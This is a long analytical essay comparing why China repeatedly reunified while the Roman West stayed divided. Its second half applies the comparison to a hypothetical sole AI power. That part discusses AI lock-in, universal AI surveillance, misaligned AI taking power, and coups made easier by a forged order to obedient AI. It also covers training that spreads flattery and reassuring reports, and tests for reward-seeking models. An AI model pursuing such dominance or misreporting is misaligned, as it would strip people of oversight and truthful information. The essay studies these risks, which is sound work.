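Suppose a region collects 90 units of revenue, and an army costs the square of its strength. If a threat of strength 9 appears on one frontier, an empire that rules the whole region can pay the 81 units needed to match it. If two equal states share the region, the one on that frontier has only 45 units and falls. Suppose instead that threats of strength 6 appear on two opposite frontiers. Two states with capitals near their own frontiers pay 36 units each and survive. An empire has to cover both frontiers from the middle. If its army loses 4 units of strength on the way, it must set out with a strength of 10, which costs 100 units, more than the empire collects.

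The empire in this example could survive by keeping two frontier armies, for 72 units. Ko and colleagues exclude this option because a second army as strong as the first tends to break away. Roman history gives some support to this reasoning. Around 300 the empire had four capitals, most of them near threatened frontiers, and in 395 it divided for good.

China faced the steppe to its north, while Europe faced Vikings, Magyars, Arabs and others from several directions. To test whether the steppe threat helped unify China, Ko and colleagues compared nomadic attacks with political unity in each decade from 220 BCE to 1839. Each additional attack was associated with a 1.2-percentage-point lower chance of unity in the same decade and a 2-point higher chance in the next. In the long run, one more attack per decade was associated with a 6.3- to 8.3-point higher chance of unity. But the evidence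 is limited, because China went from division to unity only about eight times in those two thousand years.

The position of the capitals also fits this explanation. Either Chang'an (now Xi'an) or Beijing, both near the northern frontier, was the capital for 84 percent of the years when China was unified. Neither was chosen for its wealth. Under the Han, only about 4 percent of the population lived in the region around Chang'an.

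Large farming empires partly created the steppe threat, since each side's growth pushed the other to grow. Turchin (2009), in *A theory for formation of large empires*, calls such pairs mirror empires. Herders are hard to tax, because they fight well and can move their wealth, so a large nomadic state has to live off farmers or trade routes. Turchin counts more than sixty empires before 1800 that covered at least a million square kilometres. Over 90 percent of them arose in or beside the dry belt that runs from the Sahara to the Gobi. Of fifteen full or partial unifications of China, all but the Ming began in the north, and eight began in the north-west.

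The timing does not always fit. The Qin united China in 221 BCE, about twelve years before the Xiongnu formed the first great steppe confederation. Nomads also destroyed Chinese unity in the fourth century and, if one includes the semi-nomadic Jurchen, again in 1127. Besides the danger from the north, China faced one from Tibet, whose army briefly occupied the Tang capital in 763.

Europe after 1100 is harder for the theory to explain. The Viking, Magyar and Muslim threats had eased, yet Europe became more divided, going from 61 states in 900 to 114 in 1300. Ko and colleagues accept that their model can't explain this, and suggest that the earlier division had allowed independent cities and a powerful Church to develop, which then kept Europe divided. If so, the threats from the steppe and the Vikings may explain why China and Europe first diverged, but the divergence lasted because of institutions.

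### Mountains and the northern plain

Another explanation is geographic. China's mountains lie mostly in the south and west, away from the great northern plain. Europe is less mountainous overall, with about 6 percent of its land above 1,000 metres compared with 33 percent of China proper, but the Alps, the Pyrenees and the seas separate several fertile areas of similar size.

Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues tested this with a simulation. They divided the world into hexagons about a day's walk in radius, each of which starts as an independent state. Fertile cells are more likely to fight their neighbours. When states i and j go to war, the chance that i wins is:

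Yᵢ / [(Yᵢ + Yⱼ)(1 + g)]

Y is the total farm output of each state, and g measures how much mountains, heat or cold hinder an attack. On easy ground (g = 0), two equal states each have a 50 percent chance of winning. On very rough ground (g = 2), each has a one-in-six chance, so two wars out of three end with no conquest. The winner takes one cell. Border cells can also secede, especially from states with long frontiers.

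The team ran the simulation 30 times, each time covering 1000 BCE to 1500 CE in five-year steps. They measured unity by squaring each state's share of a region and adding the results, so a region with one state scores 1 and a region split equally between two states scores 0.5. In the simulations, China passed 0.5 around 500 CE and came close to 1 by 1500, while Europe stayed at about 0.2 or below. The team then removed parts of the geography.

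| What they removed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Heat and cold | China still united much faster, though Europe was less divided by the end |
| All obstacles, including mountains and sea | Europe united too, a few centuries after China |
| Differences in fertility | Almost no change |
| All obstacles and differences in fertility | China and Europe united at a similar pace |

Either the obstacles or the pattern of good farmland is therefore enough to make China unify more readily than Europe. A state that holds the northern plain has more resources than any other and can reach the rest, so weaker states gain little by allying against it. In the third century the kingdoms of Shu and Wu allied against Wei, which held the north, but they held out only until the north recovered its strength. In Europe, alliances of several medium-sized states stopped Louis XIV and Napoleon.

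Turchin objects that the simulated empires start in the wrong place. In an earlier version of the model, only one of 49 unifications began near Xi'an, where real unifications most often started. The 2023 version includes the north-west among the starting points, but only after the team added the steppe and the region's easily worked soils to the model. So terrain alone does not predict where in China unification would begin.

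The simulation also explains the first unification better than the later ones. It takes about 1,500 years to produce a dominant state in China, starting from thousands of tiny ones, and that state then keeps growing. The real interregnums were much shorter. They began with a handful of large states that had inherited more than territory. Starting with so few states must have saved a lot of time.

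### What a conqueror could take over

A conqueror can keep a province only if he can pay the soldiers who hold it. In China, a new dynasty could rebuild the old one's land tax using household registers and officials who knew how to keep them. *Counterfactuals, Empires, and Institutions* (Koyama 2021), a review of Scheidel's book, explains that the Roman tax system gradually disappeared in western Europe. Kings increasingly rewarded their followers with land. This cost little at first, but a king who gave away an estate also gave away its income, and he or his heirs later had to bargain with the family that held it.

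Armies shrank as a result. Koyama estimates that the Roman Republic had 5.3 percent of its population under arms in 225 BCE, while most farming societies managed less than 1 percent. No medieval ruler could come near the Roman figure. Anyone who wanted to rebuild the empire would also have had to create a tax system from nothing, subdue the local nobles and independent cities, and bring the Church under control. Chinese emperors faced powerful families and rich monasteries, but no equivalent of the pope.

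The Chinese script helped because officials who spoke different dialects could read the same order. But its effect is easy to overrate, since educated Europeans shared written Latin for a thousand years after Rome fell, and it served the Church and dozens of rival courts equally well.

The administrative explanation has two weaknesses. First, the eastern Roman emperor Justinian had a working tax system in the sixth century and still could not hold the west securely. Second, good administration is partly a result of unity. Ko and colleagues point out that several unified dynasties passed before the civil service examinations, which weakened the great regional families, were perfected. The examinations may help explain why periods of division became so short after 1279, but they can't explain the reunification of 589, because the Sui had not yet created them.

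### The ideal of great unity

Chinese writers call the ideal of a single realm *dayitong*, or great unity. Because only one ruler could hold the Mandate of Heaven, a king who held half the country had trouble accepting his borders as final, and officials had a respectable reason to change sides once a winner emerged. The ideal is older than the empire. About a century before the Qin conquest, Mencius told a king that unity would settle the realm.

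But rulers could set the ideal aside when war was too expensive. In 1005 the Song made peace with the Liao state to the north, and each side recognised the other's ruler as an emperor. The peace lasted more than a century. The ideal also existed outside China. Charlemagne took the title of emperor in 800, and German rulers kept a Roman Empire in name until 1806. Indian kings aspired to be a *chakravartin*, a universal ruler. Since the ideal was present both where empires reunited and where they did not, it cannot explain the difference, though it may have made Chinese conquests easier to keep.

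### How the Sui reunited China

The Sui conquest of 589 ended the longest division in Chinese imperial history, and all four explanations are relevant to it. In the mid-sixth century two states divided the north between them, and the Chen dynasty soon took over what remained of the south. In 577 the Northern Zhou, based in the north-west, conquered the Northern Qi, its rival on the plain. In 581 Yang Jian, the regent for a child emperor of the Northern Zhou, took the throne and founded the Sui. His armies crossed the Yangtze in early 589 and captured the Chen capital within weeks.

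The Turks formed a huge steppe confederation in 552, and both northern courts bought them off with silk while keeping large armies. The Sui attacked the south only after the Turks split into eastern and western halves in the early 580s. The Turkish threat had helped build the northern army, which was free to march south once the threat weakened. This matches the delayed effect that Ko and colleagues found, although a threat that never weakened might have prevented the conquest.

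The north had far more resources than the south. Chen had about 2 million people on its registers when it fell, while the Northern Qi alone had registered about 20 million. Southern officials missed many households, but hardly enough to close that gap. The north-western state had also taken Sichuan in 553, which let the Sui build warships far up the Yangtze and send them downstream against the Chen defences. The conquerors started from the north-west, as Turchin would expect, but they needed to take the plain before they could conquer the rest of China.

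They could also tax what they held. In the 480s the Northern Wei, an earlier dynasty of steppe origin, had begun allotting land to registered households in return for taxes and labour. Its successors kept the system, and in the mid-580s Sui officials rechecked the registers and added more than 1.6 million people.

Yang Jian used the ideal of unity to justify invading the south. Before the invasion, he had 300,000 copies of an edict listing the Chen ruler's crimes distributed there. It is hard to know whether this persuaded anyone. In 590 much of the south rebelled, and the Sui had to conquer it again.

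An earlier attempt helps to separate these causes. By 383 the Former Qin state ruled the whole north and Sichuan. It invaded the south with a very large army, lost at the Fei River and collapsed. It had the same plain, rivers and ideal as the Sui, but it had conquered most of the north within the previous fifteen years, and the peoples it had absorbed broke away as soon as it looked weak. The Sui ruled a north that had spent most of the previous 150 years under one dynasty or its direct heirs. This suggests that a large territory was of little use until someone had turned it into a working state. The comparison is imperfect because the south was stronger in 383 and still held land north of the Yangtze.

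### Egypt, Iran, India and the Roman West

Explanations built to fit China and Europe will fit them, so other regions are a better test. The entries in this table are rough judgements about long periods.

| Region | Main threat from one side | One dominant core | Tax system usually survived collapse | Ideal of unity | Reunited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Repeatedly |
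| Egypt | No | Yes | Largely | Yes | Repeatedly |
| Iran | No | No | Often | Yes | Several times |
| India | Mostly | Yes, but far from the south | Seldom | Yes | Rarely |
| Roman West | No | No | No | Yes | Never |

Ancient Egypt reunited after each of three long divisions, in about 2050, 1550 and 656 BCE. It had no steppe frontier, and its enemies came from Nubia, Libya and Asia. Terrain is the obvious explanation. Almost everyone lived along one river, where boats could drift north with the current and sail south with the wind, and the desert left a defeated rival few places to go. But the inhabited land was smaller than Switzerland, so Egypt is better evidence of how easily a compact country reunites than of how a large empire does.

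Iran is nearly the reverse. Its farmland is scattered around mountains and deserts, and its rulers often faced enemies in both the west and the north-east. The Sasanian dynasty fought both Rome and steppe peoples and still lasted four centuries, which is evidence against the theory that threats from two sides break empires up. The country reunited under the Sasanians, the Seljuks, the Mongols and the Safavids, among others, though sometimes only after a long gap. Several of these conquerors came from the steppe with excellent cavalry but little experience of collecting taxes, so Persian secretaries did it for them.

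India is the hardest case to explain. The Ganges plain is as flat and fertile as the plain of northern China, and most invaders came from the north-west. Yet after the Maurya empire broke up in the second century BCE, no state ruled most of the subcontinent until the Delhi sultans did, briefly, in the fourteenth century, and then the Mughals around 1700. Turchin points out that only the north-west has an open route to the steppe and that the south was sheltered from it. The hills of the Deccan also made the south hard to hold from the Ganges. Perhaps as important, regional kings commonly granted away land and its revenue, so a conqueror inherited less of a central administration.

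Scheidel identifies seven occasions, from Justinian's wars to Napoleon's, when a dominant empire might have returned to the Roman West. Koyama thinks the first was probably the best chance. Justinian retook North Africa and Italy, but plague and invasion followed, and his successors had to fight Persians, Avars and then Arabs. Charlemagne's empire was larger than any other in the medieval West, but his grandsons divided it in 843. The Habsburgs and the French later had much better armies, but so did the coalitions against them. Scheidel argues that no small change to events would have produced a lasting empire on any of the seven occasions. That may be right, but Turchin objects that such judgements need an explicit model, because without one they rest on the historian's sense of what was plausible.

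Of the conditions compared across the five regions, the survival of a tax system best matches the outcome. This is a reason to take the administrative explanation seriously, but tax survival is also the condition historians could most easily infer from the outcome itself, because they know most about the tax records of states that lasted.

### When reunification is likely

In these cases, four conditions seem to favor reunification. None is necessary, but a region that meets most of them should reunite sooner than one that meets few.

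1. One successor state, or an outside conqueror, has more taxable wealth than all its rivals together and can reach each of them with an army. The Sui met this condition, and no European state after Rome did.
2. That state can safely leave its other frontiers with few troops for the years that the conquest takes. The Sui could do so once the Turks had split, but Justinian had to keep watching Persia.
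3. It can collect regular taxes in a conquered province within a few years, through existing registers and officials, without paying its soldiers in land.
4. No church, nobility or group of cities benefits from division and is strong enough to survive a conquest.

A historian can check all four using evidence from before the outcome. They come from the cases above, so those cases cannot confirm them. The Andes or mainland Southeast Asia would be a fairer test.

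The conditions also change over time. In Europe the third condition failed first, as taxation declined after Roman rule ended, and the fourth failed later, as the Church and the cities grew stronger. A division that lasts long enough can therefore become permanent, even if the region could easily have reunited at the start.

### How long the Chinese gaps lasted

To average the Chinese interregnums, one needs a rule for when each begins and ends. Here a gap starts when a dynasty that controlled China proper loses it and ends when the next dynasty gains control. A change of dynasty with no real gap counts as zero, and the Xin interruption of the Han does not count, because the same family returned. With the dates in the earlier table of dynasties, the eight gaps between the Qin and the Qing are:

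5 + 60 + 273 + 10 + 72 + 152 + 0 + 18 = 590 years

The gaps average about 74 years, well above the median of 39, because the division of 316–589 accounts for almost half of the total. If the Northern Song do not count as unifiers, the gaps on either side of them merge, and the average of the remaining seven rises to 105 years. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues list only the long divisions after the first unification (220–589, 907–960 and 1127–1279), which average 191 years.

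These averages include only divisions that ended, so they are a poor guide to how long a newly divided empire will stay divided. In the year 500, China and the Roman West were both divided, and an observer could not have known that China would reunite in 589 while the Roman West would still be divided fifteen centuries later.

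## Could a sole AI power decay from within?

The empires compared so far depended on farmers, soldiers and officials, and most of what weakened them worked through those people's needs and ambitions. A sole AI power might depend on very few people, or on none. The argument that it would decay anyway has two premises:

1. Unified powers decay from internal causes.
2. The same causes would be present in a sole AI power.

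If both hold, a sole AI power would probably decay as well.

The historical record supports only a weaker form of the first premise, that unified powers have often decayed from internal causes, but not always. Lost revenue and quarrels within the elite helped to ruin the Ming and the Qing, but some governments escaped a crisis through reform, and studies of how long states last disagree about whether they grow more fragile with age. The unified powers all had neighbours, too. Without neighbours, almost every fall would have internal causes, but falls could be much rarer.

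A decaying empire usually governed worse and lost control of its provinces at about the same time, but a decaying AI power could become inefficient and still control everything. It could also stay efficient and in control while its goals changed, which would matter a great deal to the people living under it but would not break it up.

### Why an AI power might last

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, reject the second premise. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They argue that AGI would make extreme lock-in possible, where some important feature of the future becomes very unlikely to change. Their "dominant institution", which has uncontested military and economic power, is close to a sole AI power. They think it could pursue almost any set of goals for millions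 of years and perhaps trillions. They argue that this is feasible but say little about how likely anyone is to build such an institution.

The argument that a sole AI power could avoid decay rests on removing the causes that ended past governments. Some rebellions succeed because a state's essential supporters, such as its soldiers, start them or fail to stop them. If AI systems that share the ruling institution's goals do the soldiers' work, there are no soldiers to change sides. Other rebellions succeed even though the supporters stay loyal, but a large enough gap in power between the state and the rebels would prevent these. AI systems also need not age, and an institution that kept copies of them in many places would not lose them to an accident or an assassin, so it would not have to replace a dying leader.

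Finnveden and colleagues consider an extreme precaution, in which one loyal AI watches each person all the time. In 2022, renting eight advanced chips, which together probably matched or exceeded the computing power of a human brain, cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching one person for a year would cost $87,600, and watching eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion, more than six times annual world output. But the price of computing has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. At those rates, it would fall a hundredfold in 8 to 26 years, which would reduce the cost of watching everyone to about 6 percent of world output.

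They think much less surveillance would probably be enough. The institution would mainly have to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or escaping into unoccupied parts of space. Their main doubt on this point is about computer security, because a hack might do worldwide damage in a centralised world but could not in a decentralised one.

Finnveden and colleagues are confident that an institution could preserve a detailed record of its goals and defend itself against outsiders. They are less sure that its AI systems would keep following those goals. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they cannot rule out every source of change. Leaving aside alien civilisations, they consider it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, and they think their arguments fairly robustly support a probability of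 at least 20 percent. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because a society could achieve that by giving up growth and new technology.

All of this assumes that someone has solved the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has solved it yet, but they expect an easier version to be solvable with enough time and money. A dominant institution would not need AI smarter than humans, its AI systems would need only roughly the right values, and it could use slow and expensive methods because it could ban unaligned rivals. Finnveden and colleagues think that if people fail to solve even this version, misaligned AI will most likely rule the world, but they do not discuss how stable its rule would be.

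Whether the old causes of decay would disappear depends on the kind of AI power. The table applies structural-demographic theory to three kinds. Its entries are inferences from the theory, not findings about AI.

| | Human government run on AI | One system and its copies | Several ruling systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surplus aspirants | Officials, officers and managers who have lost their work to AI, and young people who expected such careers | Copies that care about their own survival or influence, if there are any | The ruling systems themselves, and any newcomer strong enough to demand a share |
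| Scarce positions | Posts with authority over the AI | Time on the machines, and authority over other copies | Shares of computing power, and a say in joint decisions |
| What could run short | Payments from the owners of the machines | Computing power, energy or reliable information | Contributions to common costs |
| Who could revolt | People whose orders the AI accepts | Copies whose goals have changed | Any of the ruling systems |

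### A human government run on AI

A human government that uses AI for administration, policing and war is the closest of the three to the old empires, because it still has human elites. Automation could worsen elite overproduction even if the number of aspirants stayed the same. Suppose 1,500 people compete for 1,000 posts. If AI takes over 800 of those posts, the number of disappointed people rises from 500 to 1,300. Many of them would be former judges, officers and administrators who know one another and understand how the government works.

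The closest precedent is China's abolition of its civil service examinations in 1905. It suggests that a sudden loss of prospects is more dangerous than a low chance of success. A government that automated slowly, by not replacing people who retired, might avoid provoking the powerful. It would instead disappoint their children, who would have less experience and fewer connections.

Finnveden and colleagues note that a society with AGI could be extremely rich, so the government could probably afford generous pensions for everyone it displaced. The pensions would satisfy people who wanted a comfortable life, but not those who wanted to govern.

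The government's finances would also change if machines produced most of the wealth. Strikes and unpaid soldiers would no longer threaten the state, and its revenue would depend largely on who owned the machines. A state that owned them could raise revenue without the help of a powerful elite, unlike the medieval English kings, who needed the lords' help to collect any tax. If a few families or companies owned them, they could use their position to win tax exemptions and hide what they owned, as China's great landowners did, and the government could again run short of money even though the country was very rich.

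Displaced elites would still find it hard to revolt, because they would have no army. The Wuchang uprising of 1911 began among soldiers who turned against the dynasty, which properly aligned AI soldiers would not do. The more serious danger would come from people who had kept their authority, since elites removed more than twice as many Chinese emperors as civil wars did.

AI that obeys the government needs a rule for deciding whose orders count as the government's, for example when a president and a legislature give it opposite orders. A coup might then need only a forged order or a quiet change to the rule, and one official with the right access might be able to do what once took several regiments. Automation would prevent mutinies but could make a coup at the top easier. The winner would take over the same machines and territory, so the state would get a new ruler rather than break up.

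As a safeguard, Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the institution could store its goals in one or more AI minds, which would judge unclear cases. If officials could not overrule these judges, a plotter would gain little by taking over an office. But then the AI would be the real ruler, and humans would hold office only within limits it enforced.

Succession would remain a weakness of any human government for as long as its leaders died. In a 2005 post on Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan asks whether totalitarian regimes were short-lived by nature or by luck. The Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China moved towards a market economy after Mao died. Caplan concludes that "succession is the key to longevity". A regime has trouble raising loyal successors while freer countries exist, because successors exposed to foreign ideas may lose faith in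 the system, but without that exposure the country falls behind its rivals. The two great dangers he names are therefore technology that helps solve the succession problem and movement towards a world government.

Caplan's argument supports decay only while leaders die and must be replaced. A sole AI power would have no rival to fall behind, so it could isolate its future leaders without much risk. If AI or medicine also removed the need for successors, his argument would imply that the regime would last indefinitely.

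It is unclear how much longer rulers would last if they did not age. Finnveden and colleagues cite Anders Sandberg's estimate that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. The effect on Chinese emperors would have been greater, because 152 of the 282 in Wang's count died naturally in office. If each cause of removal acted independently and at a constant rate, the average reign without natural death would have been about 2.2 times as long (282 ÷ 130). That is still decades rather than millennia, and reigns could become much longer only if coups and civil wars stopped as well.

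Ending death would also make elite overproduction worse. A government with 1,000 senior posts, each held for 20 years on average, has about 50 vacancies a year. If nobody died or retired, no posts would open, and each new generation would add to the number of people waiting for one. The government would then have to impose term limits or rely on its machines to keep the ambitious in check.

### One system and its copies

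If one AI system ruled through copies of itself, whether elite overproduction could happen would depend on what the copies wanted. Finnveden and colleagues discuss this for digital copies of human brains. People care about their own happiness in particular, so two copies of the same selfish person could become enemies. Copies that all wanted the same state of the world would have no such reason to compete, because none of them would care which copy commanded the army.

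Selfish copies of the AI could multiply far faster than nobles did, since making one takes only a spare computer. But the ruling system could also stop making copies or switch some off, while no king had such control over the number of his nobles' younger sons. It could match the number of copies to the available computing power within hours and cut its energy use as soon as supplies ran short. A secular cycle needs a long delay between growth and its consequences, and a sole AI power would have almost no such delay.

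That leaves changes in the system's goals. Computers can store a written goal almost perfectly by comparing many copies and correcting any that differ. But if an AI system has to learn, and its goals are mixed up with everything else it knows, as they seem to be in humans, experience could change those goals even if every computer worked correctly.

Finnveden and colleagues propose several protections:

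- The institution could regularly reset its AI systems to an earlier version that it had tested thoroughly.
- Systems with little experience of a task could supervise those that had worked on it for a long time.
- In an important case, the institution could start several fresh copies, give each a different summary of the facts, and let them discuss it or vote.
- It could avoid any question that repeatedly led its systems astray, even if that meant giving up some philosophy or science.

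Voting among copies works very well against random errors. If each copy misjudges 1 percent of cases and the errors are independent, the majority of three copies is wrong about 3 times in 10,000, and the majority of five about once in 100,000. But if a misleading argument fools every copy in one case in a thousand, the majority is wrong at least that often, however many copies vote. Copies of one system have the same weaknesses, so these shared errors are the ones to worry about. Finnveden and colleagues recommend using voting only to guard against changes that are effectively random, and relying on supervision and testing for the rest.

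Resets also have drawbacks. A fresh copy has to learn what has changed in the world before it can judge a present-day dispute, and that learning could alter its goals. A supervisor that knows less than the system it checks may also mistake a sensible adjustment for disloyalty, or miss a real change because it doesn't understand the work.

Experiments on training show one way in which every copy could change in the same direction. Reinforcement learning is a method of training that makes a model's high-scoring outputs more likely. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that it can also spread habits that nobody meant to reward. For a trait that can be measured in a model's outputs, such as flattery, the change in one training step is:

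ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

T is the average level of the trait, and s is the amount of it in an output. The ratio ω is that output's probability after the step divided by its probability before. The covariance is positive when outputs with more of the trait gain probability. If half of a model's answers are flattering, and a step makes each of these 10 percent more likely and each of the others 10 percent less likely, the flattering share rises from 50 to 55 percent. Biologists use the same formula, the Price equation, to describe how natural selection changes a population.

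Soubki and colleagues first tested this in a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. The trait had no effect on the reward, but it still spread when good answers tended to have it and declined when they tended to lack it. They then trained a small language model on arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer, which was sometimes wrong, and rewarded the model only for correct answers. Over 100 training steps, the equation closely tracked how much wrong suggestions influenced the model.

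A ruling system could face similar selection without any formal training. Suppose supervisors kept the copies whose work they approved of and passed on what those copies had learned. If they approved reassuring reports more often than accurate ones, the habit of reassuring would spread until nearly all the copies shared it. This inference goes well beyond the experiment, which used one small model and does not show that an AI system changes its goals while it works. The same equation also implies that a trait cannot spread if no output has it or if every output has it equally, so frequent resets would slow this kind of change by removing most differences between copies.

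Teun van der Weij and colleagues, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), introduce a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, including traits that would make a model disloyal. An earlier essay, *Physics of RL*, uses a simplified mathematical model to argue that more varied training makes a model more likely to seek reward for its own sake. A ruling AI that had to handle every kind of task would probably need very varied training, so this result would matter if it held for real models.

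The evidence on real models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI developed a test of whether a model comes to care about pleasing its grader during training, and found that one of OpenAI's models did. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), by a course participant writing as vigji, repeated the test on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Not every kind of reinforcement learning, then, seems to produce reward-seeking. Neither result covers a system that has governed for years.

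### Several ruling systems

Several AI systems that ruled together would resemble a divided elite, each with its own goals and enough power to make trouble. None could remove the others at first, but that balance might not last. If two systems began with equal computing power and one grew 10 percent a year faster, it would be almost twice as large after seven years, so the slower one would have a reason to attack before it fell too far behind.

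They could also disagree about shared costs. An AI system with all its machines in one region might refuse to pay for defences elsewhere, much as the local clans in Wang's account of China opposed taxes. Fiscal strain could then develop even in a fast-growing economy.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest that groups with different values could settle such conflicts by together designing a new AI system that embodied a compromise and giving it the military power to enforce it. Ruling AI systems could presumably do the same. If it worked, none of them would need to trust the others' promises. But they would have to hand over their forces at about the same time, and each would have to be sure that the new system had no hidden loyalty to one of the others. The new system would then be the real ruler, and its stability would depend on whether its goals stayed the same.

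Of the three kinds, joint rule by several systems looks the most likely to break up from internal causes, because rival systems would already have separate forces and aims. A human government run on AI could change hands in a coup without dividing, and identical copies might never come into conflict.

Space travel could turn one ruling system into several. Messages between distant stars take years, so the centre could not supervise its colonies, just as a Qing emperor could not watch his tax collectors. Finnveden and colleagues do not think distance alone would cause conflict. If every expedition carried the same stable goals, colonies that later met could settle their differences by a procedure fixed in advance. But if the goals changed, nobody would notice in time to correct them.

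### A ruler that cannot align its successors

The argument for stability assumes that people know how to give AI the goals they want. If an AI system instead took power because people did not know how to do this, it would face the same problem in building any more capable successor. Finnveden and colleagues set this scenario aside, so what follows is inference.

The system could refuse to build a successor and rule through copies of itself. A company or country that stopped improving its AI would soon fall behind, but a ruler without rivals could stop without that risk. Its stability would then depend on whether its copies cooperated. They might not, because the system's goals would have come from a training process that nobody fully controlled. Those goals might therefore be inconsistent, and copies working in different circumstances might come to interpret them differently.

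If it did build successors, each handover would risk changing its goals. With a 10 percent chance of a change each time, the original goals would have only a 48 percent chance of surviving seven handovers. If a new system took over every year, the goals would probably change within a decade, and the succession problem would recur much faster than in any human dynasty.

A change of goals would not necessarily end rule by a single power. A successor that took over everything at once would be a new ruler of the same realm, as the Ming were when they replaced the Yuan with no interregnum. The realm would be more likely to break up if only some of the new systems turned out disloyal and those systems controlled some of the weapons.

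The ruling AI might also solve alignment eventually. It would have the same advantages that make alignment easier for a dominant human institution. It could take centuries, use wasteful methods and forbid anyone else to build a competitor. An early misaligned AI might therefore be unstable for a while and become much more stable later, if it survived that long.

### Rot without competition

A power could keep its goals and defeat every plot, and still become steadily worse at governing. The economist Robin Hanson raises this possibility in *Will World Government Rot?*, which observes that some systems improve with time while others decay. Life as a whole has accumulated innovations for billions of years, although individual organisms die. Industries with many firms keep improving, although individual firms grow more slowly as they age.

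Software is Hanson's clearest example of decay. Programmers add features and adapt a program to new machines, and each change connects parts that used to be separate. This makes the next change harder, until the program hardly changes. Reorganising it helps for a time, but the owners almost always replace it eventually with one written from scratch. Hanson sees the same tendency in law, which the Roman emperor Justinian had to simplify in the sixth century. He also points out that industries innovate much less when very few firms dominate them, and that strict, globally coordinated regulation made nuclear power much more expensive.

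He adds that when outside competition weakens, politicians are freer to fight one another and to use their power for private gain. A world government might therefore decay faster than an ordinary state, though he does not say that it would. He asks whether global governance is more like a competitive industry or an ageing firm, and whether keeping it simple and modular would be enough to protect it.

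Hanson's examples do not all support decay equally well. Older firms grow more slowly, but he says they are no more likely to die than young ones. For the decay of empires, he cites *Secular Cycles* and, in a note added in December 2023, the study of ageing states by Scheffer's team, so this part of his case depends on those two works.

The best reply to the software example is that AI could do the rewriting. Owners put off replacing old programs because the work is slow and expensive. An AI power with millions of capable copies could rebuild its systems every year and test each new version against the old one. But rebuilding the ruling system itself could change its goals, and keeping the old version to protect those goals would let the system become outdated.

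A power could avoid this choice by stopping change in the world around it. Software decays largely because its users and machines change, and banning new technology would remove much of that pressure. Finnveden and colleagues consider complete stagnation a workable way to prevent values from changing, at least on Earth. But such a society would have little practice in dealing with anything new, such as a previously unnoticed flaw in its own security.

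Internal competition is another possible remedy. In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, Hanson notes that governments often use competition on a smaller scale. An AI power could set departments to compete and copy the methods of the best. This would probably help with tasks that are easy to measure, such as generating electricity. It would do less for the top level of government, because a department that risks only its budget is under less pressure than a state that risks conquest. Giving the departments enough independence to threaten the centre would recreate the dangers of several ruling systems.

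In his later essays, Hanson worries more about a world government that works well. He invented futarchy, a system in which people vote on goals and betting markets predict which policies would achieve them, and he hopes it would be far more competent than existing governments. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he writes that a world government of today's type probably wouldn't last long. But a futarchy with the goals of preserving itself and pleasing its residents might block every rival while "allowing cultural drift to shrink us comfortably toward extinction".

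He uses "cultural drift" to mean that a society's customs gradually become worse suited to its survival. In the past, governments were weak and societies had to compete, which weeded out harmful customs. A strong government could protect a society from that competition for a long time, so the society could decline while its government stayed secure. A farming empire lost taxpayers and recruits when its population shrank, but a power that ran on machines would lose little or nothing if its human population shrank.

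The ruler might also lack information. Goldstein and Salib argue in *Liberalism Forever* that twentieth-century central planners failed because the knowledge they needed was scattered among millions of people. Much of it was tacit, meaning that people could act on it but not easily explain it. Prices reveal this knowledge by making people choose between goods. Better computers can help a planner combine information, but Goldstein and Salib do not see how advanced AI would replace markets in revealing it.

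A sole AI power could simply keep markets. If it didn't, it might still know more than the Soviet planners did. Where AI systems did most of the work, the ruler could inspect or copy what they had learned, though it would still have to find out what people wanted. Loyal AI officials would also have less reason to lie than the Chinese officials who reported full granaries in 1792, unless their training had taught them to send good news. Even very bad planning would not be enough to bring the ruler down. Stagnation was dangerous for the Soviet Union partly because its citizens could see that other countries were richer. The subjects of a sole AI power would have no richer country to compare it with, and no foreign army would grow stronger while it stagnated.

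## Would power gather in one hand again after an AI power fell?

A sole AI power might break up because its ruling systems came into conflict, or because distant copies developed different goals. It would leave several fragments, each an AI system or an AI-run government with its own machines and forces. China and the Roman West decayed in similar ways but only China reunited, so the cause of the break-up would probably be a poor guide to whether the fragments would reunite. The conditions that favoured reunification in the past are a better guide, though nobody can test how well they apply to AI.

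### What the fragments would inherit

A conqueror in China could take over tax registers and the officials who kept them. A fragment of an AI power would find familiar chips, software and data in its neighbour's territory and could run copies of its own loyal systems there. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, point out that killing a country's people destroys its production. An attacker who replaces a population of digital minds but leaves the hardware intact gains its production. Sharing the same technology would probably favour reunification more strongly than the Chinese registers did, but it would also make attack more tempting.

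Fragments with the same software would have the same flaws, so one cyberattack might capture several of them. This opportunity would not last, because once the fragments were enemies, each would change its passwords, rewrite its code and perhaps prepare to destroy its own data centres if it lost them. A later conqueror might inherit little, as conquerors did in western Europe after Roman taxation had disappeared.

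Force would also be easier to project than it was in China, at least on Earth. Cyberattacks do not lose strength over distance as marching armies do, and a missile can cross the planet in about half an hour. However, missiles destroy the machines an attacker wants to capture, and a fragment that could destroy the attacker's machines in return might deter the attack.

A common threat would probably be a much weaker force for reunification. The fragments would have only one another to fear, with no equivalent of a steppe confederation, and *AGI and Lock-in* cites models in which humanity's successors probably do not see an alien civilisation for billions of years. Fear of another war might unite them instead. Bostrom thinks a catastrophe could speed up the creation of a single world power, and notes that the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars. But neither organisation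 disarmed its members, so they are better precedents for cooperation than for unity.

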